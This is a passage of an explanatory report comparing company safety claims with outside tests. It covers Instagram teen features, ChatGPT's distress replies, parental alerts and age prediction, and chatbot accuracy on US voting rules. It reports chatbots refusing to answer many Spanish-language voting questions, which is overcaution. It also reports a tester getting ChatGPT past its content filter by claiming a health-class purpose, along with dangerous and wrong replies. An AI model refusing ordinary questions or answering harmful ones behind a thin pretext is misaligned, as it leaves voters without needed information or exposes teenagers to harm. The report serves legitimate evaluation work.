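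Documents may be missing because a company discouraged people from creating or keeping them. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher at Meta, claims that its lawyers interfered with research on young people's safety. Meta argued that his testimony was irrelevant to the New Mexico case, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Another former researcher, Cayce Savage, answered questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) about an interview on a young child's use of a virtual reality headset. Meta had said that companies must delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent, but Savage replied that the child's mother had explicitly consented before and during the interview. If the researchers are right, the surviving documents may make Meta look better than it was, although a plaintiff's selection from them makes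 it look worse.

People who leave may also be angry, or have joined a competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. Former staff who stay silent aren't necessarily satisfied. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI then released most former employees from these agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

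Many public statements concern a company's direction more than a particular safety proposal. Zoë Hitzig resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2026, when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig feared that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to break its own rules, as she believed had happened at Facebook. This is a prediction, so her time at the company can't prove it right.

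After Altman's October 2025 post about relaxing ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, asked the company to publish evidence that the risks had fallen. His request makes sense even if readers don't trust his account of OpenAI.

Mrinank Sharma, first author of the paper on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, gave a mixed account when he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't describe the decisions he had in mind, so the criticism is too general to check. He was also proud of having helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production. The launch of the classifiers supports that part of his account.

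Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's Codex, left the company in 2025 with a largely favourable view of it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety and that outsiders underestimated how much they did, partly because the company published so little of it. He had seen more work on practical dangers, such as self-harm, bioweapons and political manipulation, than on the long-term risk of losing control of AI. He was not on a safety team and may not have known which of the safety teams' requests management refused. His account is still compatible with Leike's, since a company can put a lot of effort into safeguards for current products while giving too little computing power to research on future systems.

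## Tests of safety features after release

Court records and leaks rarely show whether released safety features work. Outside researchers have tested them by posing as teenagers, parents and voters and recording what the products did.

### Instagram's tools for teenagers

In September 2024, Meta announced Teen Accounts on Instagram, which are private by default, limit who can message a teenager and are supposed to hide sensitive content. By 2025, Meta's website listed 53 safety features for teenagers. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, and the academic group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of them for Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). According to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*, testing two of the other six would have required uploading harmful content, and the remaining four had little to do with safety.

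The testers created accounts for imaginary teenagers, for their parents, and for adults and teenagers with bad intentions. They kept the default settings on the teenagers' accounts and wrote a realistic scenario for each feature. Béjar did a first round of testing in March 2025, and the academics worked with him on a second in June and July.

| Rating | What it meant | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Worked fully, and was on by default or offered without the user having to look for it | 8 (17%) |
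| Yellow | Worked, but users had to find it and turn it on, or it reduced the harm without preventing it | 9 (19%) |
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes, sometimes by accident | 30 (64%) |

All eight features for limiting sensitive content got a red rating. Instagram had blocked the hashtag #edrecovery because it led to material about eating disorders, but when the testers typed "#edrecov", Instagram suggested alternatives that led to similar material. A misspelt search for "starve myself" brought up accounts with such material, although Meta's AI had correctly interpreted the search on the same screen. The features against bullying and unwanted contact did somewhat better, with five of 24 rated green.

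These ratings are strict. A filter that a teenager can evade in three minutes may still protect those who never try. Even the full distress safeguard in the opening example, which prevents 72% of the harm, would be rated only yellow because it doesn't prevent all of it. The 47 features come from a list of press releases, some of which describe changes to the same tool, so the 64% is a share of announcements. It is weak evidence of how often teenagers come to harm, which the testers did not measure.

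Meta rejected the report and said it misrepresented how the tools work. Meta had also objected to a similar test in 2024, when The Wall Street Journal found that Instagram recommended sexual videos to teenagers' accounts. A Meta spokesperson called that test artificial and said that teenagers don't really use the app that way. The spokesperson also said Meta had meaningfully reduced the sensitive content teenagers might see but, according to Fairplay, provided no evidence. Both sides could be right, because a filter can reduce average exposure and still fail a scripted search, and Meta has the data to show whether its filter reduces exposure.

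Meta fixed one serious fault between the two rounds. In March, adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta had announced that this was impossible. By the summer they no longer could. However, the testers saw no sign that Meta had closed conversations adults had already started. Instagram also still recommended that teenagers follow adult strangers, who could then message any teenager who followed them.

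The problem extends beyond Instagram. *Broken, Buried, or Missing* later tested safety features on four social media platforms, checking whether each worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Of the 86 features, 51 failed, according to researchers writing on a Social Science Research Council website.

### A reporting tool and the formula

Instagram's tool for reporting harmful experiences is a good case for the formula from the opening example, because Fairplay cites Meta's own estimates for two of the formula's three shares.

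| Share | Figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases covered | **Missing** | The share of harmful experiences that users can report through the tool |
| Users for whom it is on (here, those who use it) | Under 1% of people who have a harmful experience | A separate figure for teenagers |
| Effectiveness when on | 2% of people who report get help | Whether the help stopped the harm |

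If the tool covered every kind of harm, the result would be at most

1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or two people helped for every 10,000 harmed. The real coverage must be lower, since nobody can report a message after it has disappeared, and Instagram encouraged the test accounts to turn on disappearing messages. The result is also a rate of help rather than a protective effect, because the harm has usually begun by the time someone reports it. But the formula leaves out one benefit. If a report leads Meta to remove an abuser, it also protects people who never reported anything.

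Getting more people to report wouldn't achieve much by itself. Even if everyone who was harmed used the tool, most would get no help if the tool still helped only 2% of them. Part of the difficulty is that moderators look for broken rules, and more than 90% of the content that users reported for bullying broke none. This is often because a cruel message looks harmless to someone who doesn't know the context.

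### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to users in distress. Using its own definitions of a good reply, the company estimated that the update reduced poor replies in real conversations by 65–80% compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, with the older GPT-4o as the baseline. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind and compared the results with those of the previous GPT-5 model. The last column of the table converts the automated test scores into reductions in the share of replies that failed to meet OpenAI's standards. On self-harm, for instance, the share that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%, so the share that failed to meet them dropped from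 23% to 9%.

| Subject of the conversation | Reduction in real use | Reduction according to clinicians | Reduction in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 94% |

Combining these columns would be a mistake. On psychosis and mania, the clinicians counted 61 poor replies from the new model for every 100 from GPT-4o. If 61 were also 65% fewer than August's GPT-5 would have given, the August model would have given about 174, making it much worse than GPT-4o. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the conversations and graders differed between the columns.

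The clinicians' ratings are the closest thing here to an outside opinion, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. Its network of experts also wrote ideal replies, and some people may have done both, in which case they partly judged the model against their own advice.

OpenAI did not publish the share of poor replies in real use, before or after the update. A 65% reduction would leave 7% if the share had been 20%, but 0.7% if it had been 2%. The automated tests can't provide this share because they use only difficult conversations. OpenAI also warned that distressed conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

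### Parental controls, age prediction and break reminders

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in 2025. Shortly before, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found gaps in the controls and rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall.

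One of the controls alerts parents in an emergency. If OpenAI's software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case, and in an emergency they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents with linked accounts get these alerts only "in limited situations".

Two small tests of these alerts had opposite results. A tester for BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* created an account for a fictional 13-year-old, sent explicit statements of suicidal intent over several weeks and reported that the alerts failed. AirDroid ran a similar test in June 2026, and the alerts reached the parent within two minutes. Both companies sell monitoring products that compete with OpenAI's controls, so BrightCanary had a reason to publicise a failure, and AirDroid's good result is a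 little more convincing. OpenAI may also have improved the alerts between the tests. Neither test can show how often the alerts reach parents in real cases.

AirDroid found a weakness in ChatGPT's content filter. ChatGPT redirected a request about extreme beauty ideals, but answered in detail after the tester added that it was for a health class presentation.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families have linked their accounts. If uptake matched that of Snapchat's supervision tools, about 0.7%, even a perfect alert system would cover only about seven teenagers in 1,000.

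Age prediction avoids this problem because parents don't have to do anything. The software, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, restricts content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual role play. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, adults restricted by mistake can remove the restrictions by taking a selfie for an identity-checking company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) describes adults who got stuck in the teenage version and resented having to hand over more personal details.

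These complaints don't reveal the error rate. Software that misjudged only 1% of 500 million adults would still restrict five million people, and many of them would complain. Teenagers whom it mistakes for adults have no reason to complain. A proper test would need accounts whose owners' ages the testers know, and would have to track them for a while because predictions can change, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

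Estimating a user's age correctly is useful only if the chatbot then behaves differently. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) therefore presents a method for auditing popular chatbots that records both the age they estimate and what they do in response.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with stronger safeguards, more parental alerts and limits on how humanlike the chatbot can seem. It starts automatically when age prediction software identifies the user as a known or suspected teenager. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky supported the idea of a separate mode but had not yet been able to test it, and they asked OpenAI for evidence that it works.

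There is even less evidence on break reminders. OpenAI has added "gentle reminders" to long ChatGPT sessions, but its October 2025 figures don't include whether anyone takes the break. Meta discontinued Instagram's Take a Break reminder but still listed it as a safety feature in 2025. Teen Accounts now send a notification after 60 minutes of daily use. A company could easily test such reminders by showing them to a random half of users and comparing how long each half stays, though shorter sessions wouldn't prove that anyone was better off.

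### Chatbots on voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI search features. The testers used popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to ask about 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

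Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Other companies use this interface to send text straight to the model and build its replies into their own products. One safeguard is a banner that directs people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the banner appears on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own website. A voter who uses Claude through another company's app would presumably not see it.

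The testers replied that they got similar results on the web version. If so, the interface doesn't explain most of Claude's errors. A banner might still have helped real voters, because someone who read a wrong deadline could follow the link to the right one. A test that grades only the written answer would count an error even then. To settle the dispute, someone would have to ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and record everything the user sees.

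Even if correct, Anthropic's defence would be only partly reassuring, because people who use Claude through other companies' products would have less protection without knowing it. The issue had also come up before 2026. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that two companies had blamed the developer interface for poor results in an earlier test. Anthropic said at the time its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later.

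Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that the company had also run its own test, asking two Claude models more than 600 questions about the midterms. The models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, which Anthropic took to mean that users consistently get up-to-date information. But a model can find an old page or misread a new one, so it could search 95% of the time and still give many wrong answers.

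Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. The products also gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Refusing to answer may prevent some errors, but it leaves voters without the information they need.

Other tests that year produced very different failure rates, partly because they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) separated answers that were only incomplete from those that could mislead a voter. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI that also judged bias and the choice of sources. In *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center checked whether ChatGPT and Google's AI sent people to their state's official election website.

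| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step | 5.9% |
| ISD | Could meaningfully mislead a voter | 12% |
| Gardner | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| States United Democracy Center | No referral to the official state website | Over 50% |
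| Forum AI | Inaccurate, biased or based on poorly chosen sources | 90% |

A company could truthfully cite the first row, and a critic could cite the last. The first two rows matter most to a voter who needs to know when to register.

### Comparing company figures with outside tests

In August 2025, outside researchers judged more than half of ChatGPT's replies to users presented as teenagers to be dangerous. Two months later, OpenAI reported that 91% of its new model's replies on self-harm met the company's standards. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI had changed the model in between. The outside researchers also asked about drugs and extreme diets, and used their own definition of a dangerous reply.

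OpenAI tried to break its product with deliberately hard automated tests and also measured ordinary use. The outside test in Innovating for the Public Good used questions that ordinary people type into Google. Adversarial tests are better for finding faults, such as the one that let adults message teenagers, while data on ordinary use are better for estimating how many people a fault affects. Outsiders rarely have access to those data, so they can't easily check a company's estimate. But they could score a sample of the same replies if the company released them with the users' identities removed.

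Even a figure that everyone accepted would only compare the new version with the old one. Suppose that reviewers rejected a more ambitious proposal, and that August's model gave 100 poor replies and October's gave 35. OpenAI would report a 65% reduction however well the rejected proposal would have worked. If it would have left 30 poor replies, rejecting it made little difference to users, but if it would have left five, users got seven times as many poor replies as they needed to.

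A company could compare the fuller version of a safety feature with the version it plans to ship by giving the fuller one to a random group of users and the planned one to everyone else. If the feature is opt-in, the company could simply turn it on by default for a random tenth of users. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would need very many users, and the company would have to track what happened to them as well as what the chatbot wrote.
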